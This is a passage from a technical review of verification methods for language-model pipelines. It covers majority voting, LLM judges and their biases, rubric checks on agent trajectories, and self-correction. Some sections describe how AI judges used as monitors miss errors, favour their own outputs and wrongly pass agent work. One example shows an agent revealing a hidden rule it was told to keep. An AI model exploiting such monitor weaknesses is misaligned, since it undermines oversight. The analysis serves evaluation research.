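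A model's average accuracy over a whole benchmark can satisfy the competence condition, but samples across the benchmark are not independent. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of a set of yes-or-no questions and 30% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 60%, and a majority vote among independent voters with that accuracy would approach perfection as voters were added. But if one of the model's samples is wrong, the question is probably a hard one, and the next sample will probably be wrong too. With more samples, majority voting on this benchmark approaches 50% accuracy, because it gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong.

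The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and traces it to common causes such as shared evidence or a shared perspective. Samples from one model have common causes that include the weights, the training data and the wording of the prompt. As the number of samples grows, voting accuracy therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most likely answer is correct, ignoring ties. That share may be well below coverage.

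Using several different models does not remove all the shared causes of error. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which used votes from 28 models on four tasks, notes that language models often err on the same cases. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine models acting as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

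### Hard science questions

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often voting lowers accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a difficult benchmark of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. The wrong options are designed to look plausible. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each question at least 64 times. For every question, Bahuguna compared the expected accuracy of a 64-sample vote with that of a single sample.

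Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, but it raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama. A system that had to answer the whole benchmark would therefore still do better with voting, despite the paper's title. The average can rise even when most questions get worse, because voting can gain more on some questions than it loses on others. If a model gets a question right 10% of the time, voting can lose only those 10 points, but if the correct answer is the most common at 45%, voting can gain 55.

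The results are more damaging to using agreement as a gate. On GPQA Diamond, high agreement was a poor sign of correctness: when at least three quarters of Qwen's samples agreed, the answer they shared was right only 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, hardly better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. On GSM8K, by contrast, Wang, Wei and colleagues had found that answers with more votes were more often right, and they had suggested treating low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

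A pipeline can still save computation by stopping when early samples agree. Bahuguna tested a rule that drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least six agreed, and otherwise used a 64-sample vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of always using 64 samples, and it needed about a third fewer samples. Adaptive-Consistency, published by Aggarwal and colleagues in 2023, similarly stops sampling once the answers converge. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, cites savings of up to 7.9 times for a loss of less than 0.1% in accuracy.

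More capable models make fewer errors, but those errors can be just as consistent. Bahuguna cites Zhang and others (2026), who tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on financial questions and reworded each question without changing its meaning. The models answered about nine in ten questions correctly, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8 across the wordings.

### Voting with stronger models

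If a model is nearly always right, voting has few errors left to correct. Loo tested Google's Gemini 2.5 models with up to 20 samples per question. The smaller model, Flash-Lite, gained 0.4 percentage points on HotpotQA, where each question requires facts from several documents, but used about 20 times as many tokens. The larger model, Pro, went from 98% to 99.6% on MATH problems with 15 samples, at about 15 times the cost. Loo recommends saving the method for problems that a model does not reliably solve in one attempt.

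That advice is sensible, but the experiment is weak evidence against voting. Another language model read the solutions and chose the most consistent answer, so the slight decline Loo saw for Flash-Lite on MATH beyond 15 samples may come from that model's mistakes rather than from voting. The Flash-Lite tests covered only 250 questions, so 0.4 points is a single question. For Pro, the error rate fell from 2% to 0.4%, and three samples were enough to reach 0.8%. That improvement could justify the extra tokens when errors have serious consequences.

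Many newer models also reason at length before they answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether this makes their errors more alike. The study included two sizes of Qwen3, which has a reasoning mode that users can switch on and off, so the modes could be compared with the same weights. These two models and four others answered 1,171 questions eight times each, for 74,944 samples in total. Three of the question sets were open-ended mathematics and two were multiple-choice.

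For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two wrong answers drawn at random are the same. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, this probability is

C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

If three samples answer 12 and one answers 15, all wrongly, half of the pairs of answers match, so C is 6/12, or 0.5. Switching reasoning on raised average C in all ten comparisons that used the same model and questions with reasoning on and off. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on MATH problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. C also rose on the questions that both modes got wrong at least twice, in all nine comparisons with enough such questions, so the increase was not just a result of the two modes failing on different questions.

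More concentrated errors should make voting less useful, but reasoning also made the models right more often. Fewer than half the samples were right on 13.6% of questions with reasoning, down from 36.9% without it. On MATH problems, voting over eight samples instead of taking one removed about a quarter of the errors, both for reasoning models and for the others. Voting produced a wrong answer to a question that a model mostly got right in at most 0.2% of cases. When fewer than half the samples were right, voting found the correct answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, but this difference is too uncertain to show that reasoning made voting less effective on such questions. The study supports voting with reasoning models more than its title suggests.

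Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, measured how much a majority vote could be improved. They gave 150 competition problems to three open reasoning models and took 16 samples per problem. The vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and at least one sample was right in 87.7%, so even a perfect selector could have gained only about nine points. In 57% of the cases where the vote was wrong, no sample contained the correct answer, so only a method that produced new answers could have helped. Taking eight more samples from the same model seldom helped, because five or more of them rarely agreed on a different answer.

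### Weighting votes by confidence

Other researchers have looked for better weights than the solution probabilities that Wang, Wei and colleagues tried. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) describes a method meant to reduce the number of samples that voting needs. The model rates its own confidence in each solution, and the system normalises these scores and uses them to weight the votes, much as Uesato and colleagues used verifier scores. A temperature setting controls how much the weights differ, and at very high values they are all equal, which makes the method a plain vote.

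*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) instead uses the probabilities of the tokens in each solution. According to *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), the method can average a confidence measure over the whole solution or over part of it, such as the end. It then weights each solution's vote by that average, and may first keep only the most confident 10% or 90% of solutions. In tests with 512 samples per question, weighting votes by confidence in the opening tokens typically did no better than a plain vote, because a solution's opening mostly restates the problem and plans the work.

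A confidence score may be safer as a weight than as the sole basis for choosing a solution. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) describes tests of a score that was based on a model's internal activity and was only weakly related to correctness. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave worse results as the number of samples grew. Cobbe and colleagues had reduced the same problem by taking a vote among their verifier's top candidates.

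Althoubi compared weighted with plain voting in 280 tests, covering seven weighting methods, eight models and five question sets, and found no significant improvement from weighting after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. The study used only eight samples per question and no filtering, so it doesn't settle whether discarding the least confident of 512 solutions helps.

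Bahuguna's measurements suggest why weights add so little. In a second set of samples from Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna compared the probability of the option letter the model wrote with that of the next most likely letter. Even in samples that differed from the most common answer, the written letter was typically at least 780 million times as probable as the next. The reasoning had apparently determined the answer before the model wrote the letter. Higher confidence went with somewhat higher accuracy across different questions, but Bahuguna found no detectable relationship among samples for the same question, which are the ones a weighted vote compares.

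Whether a model repeats its answer after redoing part of a solution seems a more promising signal. Iwase and colleagues (2026), whose work Bahuguna summarises, cut off a solution partway and have the model finish it again. The model reproduced its original answer more often for correct solutions than for wrong ones in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark. This method requires generating more text than the vote alone.

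### Answers that are hard to compare

Counting votes requires a way to tell when two answers are the same. For numbers, simple rules are usually enough, such as treating 0.5 and 1/2 as equal. Wang, Wei and colleagues limited their method to questions with a fixed set of possible answers, but suggested that it could work for free text if a system could tell whether two outputs agree. A language model can make that judgment, so that outputs with the same meaning count as votes for the same answer even when their wording differs.

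Grouping answers introduces its own errors. Suppose 60% of the samples give the right answer, split evenly among three wordings, and 40% give a wrong answer in a single wording. If the system treats the three wordings as different answers, the wrong answer wins with 40% of the votes against 20% for each of the others. If it merges answers that are worded similarly but differ in meaning, it may count votes for a wrong answer as votes for the right one.

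A system can compare candidate programs by running them on the same inputs and grouping those that return the same outputs. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues note in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) that leading coding systems often vote on program outputs. Programs in the same group may still behave differently on other inputs, and they may share a bug.

In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) applied voting to an agent's actions. At each step, their web agent sampled several actions, such as clicking a button or typing into a form. A language model merged equivalent actions, such as answering "N/A" and answering "Not found", and the agent carried out the most frequent one. They tested this on WebArena-Lite, which has 165 tasks that a program can check, and Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on real websites.

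| Actions sampled per step | WebArena-Lite, tasks completed | Online-Mind2Web, tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

On WebArena-Lite, taking ten samples per step raised the agent's score by 4.4 points but used nearly ten times as many tokens. On Online-Mind2Web, every increase in the number of samples made the agent perform worse. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes were still split among similar actions that were worded differently, particularly in longer runs. That explanation is plausible but untested. The Online-Mind2Web figures also come from single runs graded by a language model.

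Voting on every step was far more successful in an artificial task. Meyerson and colleagues' system, MAKER, completed more than a million steps of the Towers of Hanoi without a mistake. In this puzzle, the player moves disks one at a time between three pegs and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with 20 disks, the number they used, takes 1,048,575 moves. MAKER called a language model separately for each move and kept sampling until one answer led every other by a set number of votes. It discarded badly formatted responses, because a formatting error can be a sign of faulty reasoning.

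Their formula shows how a few extra votes can make this possible. If the correct answer to a step has probability p and a single wrong answer has the rest, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 0.99, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million steps, which gives the whole run about a 34% chance of success. A lead of four votes raises the chance to about 99%.

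The puzzle suits voting much better than web browsing does. Identical moves match exactly, so the system does not need a model to group them. The researchers also divided the task in advance into steps small enough for the model to be right most of the time. On a step where p is below one half, raising k would make the wrong move more likely to win.

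## Language models as judges, from 2023

Majority voting needs answers that match, and Cobbe and colleagues needed an answer key to train their verifier, but many tasks have neither. In one question from the MT-Bench benchmark, the model has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii and then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A program can check the first letters but not whether the post is engaging, and majority voting wouldn't work because 40 samples would give 40 different posts.

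People can compare model outputs, but this is slow and costs money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) tested whether a strong language model could replace them. This LLM judge reads the question and the output, then writes a verdict with an explanation. It needs a prompt but no training specific to judging.

### MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

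Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of language-model judges with two sets of human votes. The first set came from MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, such as writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers. The second set came from Chatbot Arena, where the public put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The team used 3,000 of the 30,000 votes cast in the Arena's first month.

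"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" (2023) describes three ways of judging. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it gives one answer a score, for example out of 10. In reference-guided grading, the prompt also includes a correct solution. The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly as systems are added, since six systems make 15 pairs and 100 make 4,950. Single-answer grading avoids this growth, but it can miss small differences between answers, and its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

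On the first-turn questions of MT-Bench, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts matched human votes 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. These figures exclude ties, which removes over a third of GPT-4's comparisons. When ties are included, and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers are counted as ties, the rates are 66% and 63% respectively. Agreement ranged from about 70% for well-matched systems to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

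Human preferences are somewhat changeable, too. When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its reasoning. These people found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Newer judges have hardly improved on this measure. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on MT-Bench, and leaving out ties they agreed with people between 79% and 85% of the time. The paper recommends Cohen's kappa instead, which corrects for agreement by chance:

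κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected from chance, so a kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a kappa of only 0.51 despite 85% raw agreement. Chance explains only part of this gap, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. With three possible verdicts and a chance level of one third, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from the ties that the raw figure leaves out.

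### Order, length and formatting

A judge has position bias if its verdict depends on the order of the answers. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked judges to compare the two answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65% of cases and an early Claude model in only 24%. Claude chose the first answer in 75% of cases, partly because it favoured the label "Assistant A". The test is hard because two answers from the same model may be equally good.

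Researchers now report position bias in two ways, which can give different results. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer was from one half, and found a gap of 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. But a judge that wrongly favours the first answer on some pairs and the second on others can score close to zero on this measure. The flip rate captures both kinds of error because it counts every verdict that changes when the answers swap places. Its median across 16 judges was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on a harder benchmark. On summaries, *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found flip rates from 24% to 53% when judges had to choose a winner.

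Position bias can also vary with the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed little on MT-Bench, where it scored 0.041. But when it compared pairs of summaries in both orders for *BayesJudge* (2026), it chose whichever summary came second both times in 794 cases, and whichever came first both times in only one. Repeating a judgment doesn't reveal the bias, because a judge can be consistently biased. Qwen 3 8B had the strongest position bias of the 21 judges, yet agreed with itself almost perfectly on repeated runs.

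The usual remedy for position bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and to declare a winner only if the same answer wins both times. This doubles the number of judge calls, and a pipeline that must submit an answer still needs a rule for when the two verdicts disagree. Randomising the order needs only one call per comparison and works for averages over many comparisons, but it leaves each individual verdict as biased as before.

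Zheng and colleagues tested for length bias by padding 23 answers that contained lists with a reworded copy of each answer's own list. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version in 21 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. Recent results conflict. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* used pairs of answers constructed to isolate each bias and found that Llama and two Gemini models clearly preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred shorter ones. Constructed pairs test bias better, because the longer answer in an ordinary pair may be more complete.

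Soumik found that most judges favoured text with headings and bullet points over plain prose. This formatting bias was the largest effect in the study and much stronger than position bias. A combination of remedies raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with the reference labels to 71.0%, slightly above Claude Sonnet 4, which used the same remedies and cost about 15 times as much.

### A judge's own outputs

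Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave itself one 25 points higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had limited data and the differences were small. A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of nine models' answers to control for differences in quality, and still found that judges favoured their own answers and those of models from the same family.

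Tasks with a known right answer allow a cleaner test. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether outputs met criteria that a program could verify. They looked only at failures and calculated

(share of its own failures that the judge passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes).

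If a judge passes 6% of its own failures and 4% of other models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. On a coding benchmark where judges predicted whether a program would pass each hidden test, most judges had ratios above 1, and GPT-5's was about 20. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so its high ratio partly reflects how rarely it passed other models' failures.

The ratio may arise because a model that misread a problem when writing the code misreads it again when judging, so it doesn't show that a judge recognises and favours its own work. Either way, a gate has a higher false-accept rate on outputs from the model that does the checking. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce self-preference and could worsen it, according to Tech Times'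 *When AI Grades AI* (2026).

### Preferring an answer and finding an error

A language-model judge can match human preferences and still miss errors. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade wrong solutions to ten mathematics questions, and it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. It could solve some of these problems when asked separately, but the solutions it was grading misled it. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced the failures to six, though it often copied mistakes from the solution it was grading. The failures fell to three when GPT-4 first wrote a solution without seeing the candidate and was then given that solution as a reference.

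Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built *JudgeBench* to test whether language-model judges can tell correct responses from incorrect ones. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions several times and kept only those it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The benchmark has 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same question. Because the same model wrote both, their style offers little evidence of which is correct. The judge sees each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as wrong.

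GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best model tested, OpenAI's o3-mini with high reasoning effort, scored 80.9%. A judge that guessed separately each time would pick the right response in both orders only 25% of the time, so Tan and colleagues are too harsh in describing GPT-4o's score as just above random guessing.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The table shows Norman and colleagues' results from March and April 2026. They left out ties and did not require the same verdict in both answer orders, so their JudgeBench scoring is more lenient than the original. GPT-4o scores 66.7% under their method.

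| Judge | MT-Bench: agreement with people | JudgeBench: correct response chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |

The five judges agree with human preferences about equally often on MT-Bench, but on JudgeBench Llama misses about a third of the errors and Gemini fewer than one in 25. A developer who chose a validator by its agreement with human preferences could easily pick one that misses many errors.

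Even a score of 96% may not carry over to newer models, because it measures how well a judge detects errors made by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Tan and colleagues also built pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses, and Sonnet scored 44.8% on these, compared with 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs. A validator for a newer generator will face that generator's errors, which may be much harder to detect.

Tan and colleagues also found that, overall, each model judged about as well as it solved the same problems, but the balance differed by subject. GPT-4o judged 75% of the mathematics pairs correctly and solved 59% of the problems. In coding, it judged 60% of the pairs correctly and solved 74% of the problems, perhaps because reading code without running it is a poor way to find bugs.

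### Rubrics and panels

A rubric replaces the general question of which answer is better with a list of specific criteria. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this might help. The study had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 separate attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, yet all 19 agreed on which was more specific. Across all pairs, judges that chose different winners still agreed on 86% of attributes. Much of their disagreement was about how much each attribute should count.

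Cao and colleagues kept the judges' views on the attributes and learned new weights from labelled examples, which raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Reweighting would do less for error detection, because it can't correct a judge's mistaken view of the facts. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64% of the time and on whether the final answer was correct 66% of the time.

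Rubrics don't remove self-preference either. Pombal and colleagues still found it when the criteria were fully objective, though it was worse in pairwise comparison. On HealthBench, which grades medical conversations against criteria written by people, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

Another remedy is to use several judges. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed a panel of smaller models from different families. According to *LLM-FACETS* (2026), the panel outperformed a single large judge and cost up to seven times less. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The benefit of adding judges shrinks quickly as the panel grows. In tests on sentiment and toxicity, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found that adding a second judge reduced bias more than adding any later one.

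A panel can also do worse than its best member, particularly when judges share errors. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare nine systems on 4,000 Chatbot Arena questions. The two best judges each ordered two of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human votes, while a majority vote of all five judges differed on four. A developer with enough labelled examples to identify the best judge may do better using it alone.

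### Rubrics for agents' work

Agents produce longer outputs than chatbots, and the evidence for a verdict may be spread over many steps. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduced RuVerBench to measure how well judges assess such outputs. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one output with one criterion, and the judge must determine whether the output meets the criterion. Research reports, which average 7,100 tokens, account for 1,615 items, and coding-agent trajectories, which average 49,400 tokens, account for the other 843. Two groups of people independently labelled every item. They agreed on 90.4% of the items and resolved the rest by rechecking the evidence.

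In one example, adapted from a real case, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid this and tell it not to mention the rule. The agent refuses, but cites the rule. A language-model judge then checks whether the agent avoided quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The judge wrongly passes the agent because it kept the key secret, which is a different requirement.

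Peng and colleagues scored judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of met and unmet criteria that a judge identifies correctly. Guessing scores 50%. The best judge of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7%, and the best judge of coding trajectories, GPT-5.4, scored 89.4%. The paper calls the remaining errors substantial noise, which is fair for anyone relying on a single verdict, but human annotators did about as well, matching the final labels at 94.5% for reports and 90.5% for trajectories. The benchmark is somewhat easier than real use because the team removed about 6% of the original criteria as ambiguous or impossible to verify.

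The strongest judges made different mistakes. On coding trajectories, GPT-5.4 tended to be strict and treated optional conditions as requirements, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this difference. A judge that accepts 95% of correct trajectories and 15% of incorrect ones scores 90%, and so does a judge that accepts 85% of correct trajectories and 5% of incorrect ones. The second would be the safer check on an agent that can delete files.

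On a fifth of the benchmark, the team tested three choices that a developer has to make:

- **Wording of the prompt.** On coding trajectories, an instruction to require explicit and complete satisfaction raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording. The same instruction cost Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six models in this test, 9.2 points, so strong judges need testing as well.
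- **Criteria per call.** Checking several criteria at once saves rereading a long trajectory. With four or five coding criteria in one call, every model lost accuracy, often by more than ten points. On research reports the effect was small and went in both directions.
- **Repeated votes.** Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority helped a little, more on coding than on research. Three to five votes gave most of the gain.

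### Ranking systems and deciding on one output

Most of this research used judges to compare systems, and errors in such comparisons can cancel out across many questions. Suppose one system gives the better answer to 70% of 1,000 questions, and a judge picks the better answer only 60% of the time. The better system wins 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of the comparisons on average, and it comes out ahead in over 99% of such tests. A pipeline that used the same judge to choose between two candidates would submit the worse one 40% of the time.

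In Han and Kim's results, the two judges that ranked the systems best, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, agreed only weakly with individual votes, with kappas of 0.27 and 0.30. Part of that disagreement comes from the voters, since only one person voted on each comparison. However, averaging does not help if a judge's errors lean in one direction. GPT-6 Luna ordered 15 of the 36 pairs of systems differently from the human votes.

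A judge that scores every system too high can still rank them correctly. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) had three small judge models grade answers to 615 questions using a checklist and a reference solution, and concluded that changing the judge did not significantly alter the comparison between models. It measured agreement by correlation, which ignores how high or low a judge's scores are overall. That overall level matters when a pipeline uses a fixed threshold to accept or reject outputs. If one judge typically gives 8 out of 10 where another gives 6, a threshold of 7 accepts most outputs with the first judge and rejects most with the second.

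Requiring an output to meet many criteria makes a validation step stricter than its designer may expect. If a judge recognises each met criterion 90% of the time and its errors are independent, an output that meets all ten criteria has only a 35% chance of passing. Requiring several judges to agree has a similar effect. If three judges each accept 90% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones, and their errors are independent, all three will accept 73% of correct outputs and less than 1% of wrong ones. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies committees that accept a database query only when every judge approves it, and checks their decisions by running the queries.

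## Whether a model can check its own work, from 2023

The simplest way to add validation to a pipeline is to have the model check its own answer. After the model answers, the program prompts it to look for mistakes and answer again. Researchers call this self-correction, or intrinsic self-correction if the model gets no new information between the two answers.

Asking a model to check its own work rests on the hope that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one. Checking a finished sudoku takes a couple of minutes, for example, while solving it may take an hour. Two methods from 2023 applied this idea to language models. In one of them, Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, a model writes an output, comments on it, rewrites it and repeats the cycle. Its developers wrote that a model whose first output falls short "can often provide useful feedback and improve its own output accordingly".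 In one test, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, and refinement raised the share of the concepts it included from 44% to 67%.

In Reflexion, by Shinn and colleagues, an agent writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and tries again with those notes in its prompt. The paper compares the notes to a gradient, which shows how to adjust a neural network during training, because they give the agent "a concrete direction to improve upon".

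### What the early gains depended on

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) repeated earlier self-correction experiments with and without an answer key. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again with the review in its prompt, for up to two rounds. With the key, which Reflexion had also used, a program compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the revisions once they matched.

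| Model and test | First answer | After two rounds, no key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonsenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key prevents a model from changing a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, it would also let a program eventually find the right option by trying a different one after each rejection. Without the key, every model was less accurate after two rounds of self-correction than before. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

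One GSM8K problem asks what Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When it was then told to find problems with its answer, it reported a mistake that did not exist and changed the answer. That instruction implies there is an error, so Huang and colleagues also tried neutral wordings on two other models. Even with the best wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K was half a percentage point lower than that of its first answers.

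Huang and colleagues found two other problems with earlier work. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. Its developers had compared a debate that used nine responses with a majority vote among only three. On GSM8K, debate with nine responses scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among nine scored 88.2%. Self-Refine's gain on the concepts task came partly from a first prompt that did not clearly ask for all the concepts. When Huang and colleagues added that request, the first attempt included 81.8% of the concepts, and refining it lowered the figure to 75.1%.

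### Puzzles with an exact checker

In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) chose tasks whose solutions a short program can check exactly. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, no two connected points may share a colour. In Blocksworld, the player must find a sequence of moves that rearranges blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its vocabulary disguised.

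GPT-4 attempted 100 instances of each. In the self-critique version, a second GPT-4 call judged each solution. If it found a fault, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all previous attempts, for up to 15 rounds. In other versions, an exact checker replaced the second call, and the team varied how much feedback GPT-4 received, down to none. In the version without feedback, GPT-4 received the original prompt up to 15 times, and the checker accepted the first correct solution.

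| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker: "wrong" only | Exact checker: first error named | Exact checker: no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected correct solutions. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 correct Mystery Blocksworld plans. It seldom accepted wrong solutions on these two tasks, but it rejected almost everything, so this doesn't show that it could recognise errors. In Game of 24, it sometimes calculated that an expression equalled 24 and still marked it wrong.

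On three tasks with an exact checker, telling the model what its error was did no better than telling it only "wrong", and repeating the original prompt 25 times solved more instances than any form of feedback. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having enough guesses and a sound checker. That conclusion is too broad for Blocksworld, where naming the first error solved 87% of instances, compared with 60% for a bare "wrong" and 72% for 25 fresh attempts. Blocksworld is also the only task where self-critique helped.

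### The break-even rule

Whether self-correction helps depends on four rates and on how good the first answers are. Let a be the share of first answers that are right. The validator flags a share c of the wrong answers (the catch rate), and revision fixes a share r of those (the repair rate). It also flags a share f of the right answers (the false-alarm rate), and revision ruins a share s of those (the spoil rate). The change in accuracy is then rescues minus regressions:

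gain = (1 − a)·c·r − a·f·s.

Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give this formula in slightly different notation. The catch rate is one minus the false-accept rate, and the false-alarm rate is one minus the true-accept rate. Revision raises accuracy only if

(c·r) / (f·s) > a / (1 − a).

The right-hand side grows quickly as the generator improves. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives values of 3 for a generator that is right 75% of the time and 19 for one that is right 95% of the time. Suppose a validator catches 60% of errors and half of those get repaired, but it also wrongly flags 10% of right answers and 40% of those become wrong.

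| First answers right | Rescues per 1,000 | Regressions per 1,000 | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 750 | 75 | 30 | +45 |
| 950 | 15 | 38 | −23 |

The validator is equally good in both rows, but in the second it has few errors to fix and could wrongly change many correct answers. To break even at 95%, it would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to about 4%. At 99%, it would need a rate below 0.8%.

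GPT-4's GSM8K results show how little a strong generator can gain from self-correction. It answered 191 of 200 questions correctly at first, and 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich notes that these totals mean it changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones. Even if it had corrected all nine wrong answers, getting ten of the 191 right ones wrong would have lowered its score.

More rounds do not change the balance if the rates stay the same. By the formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), accuracy approaches

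cr / (cr + fs),

wherever it started. With the rates above this is 88%, so repeated revision would slowly raise the 75% generator to 88% and lower the 95% generator to the same level.

A model can repair an error without first catching it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong answers to mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku labelled only 10% of them as wrong but fixed 29% when asked to check and correct them, probably because it solved the problems from scratch. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% as wrong and fixed 27%. For a system that always revises, it is enough to measure the products cr and fs directly, as the shares of wrong answers fixed and right answers spoiled.

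### Bringing in outside evidence

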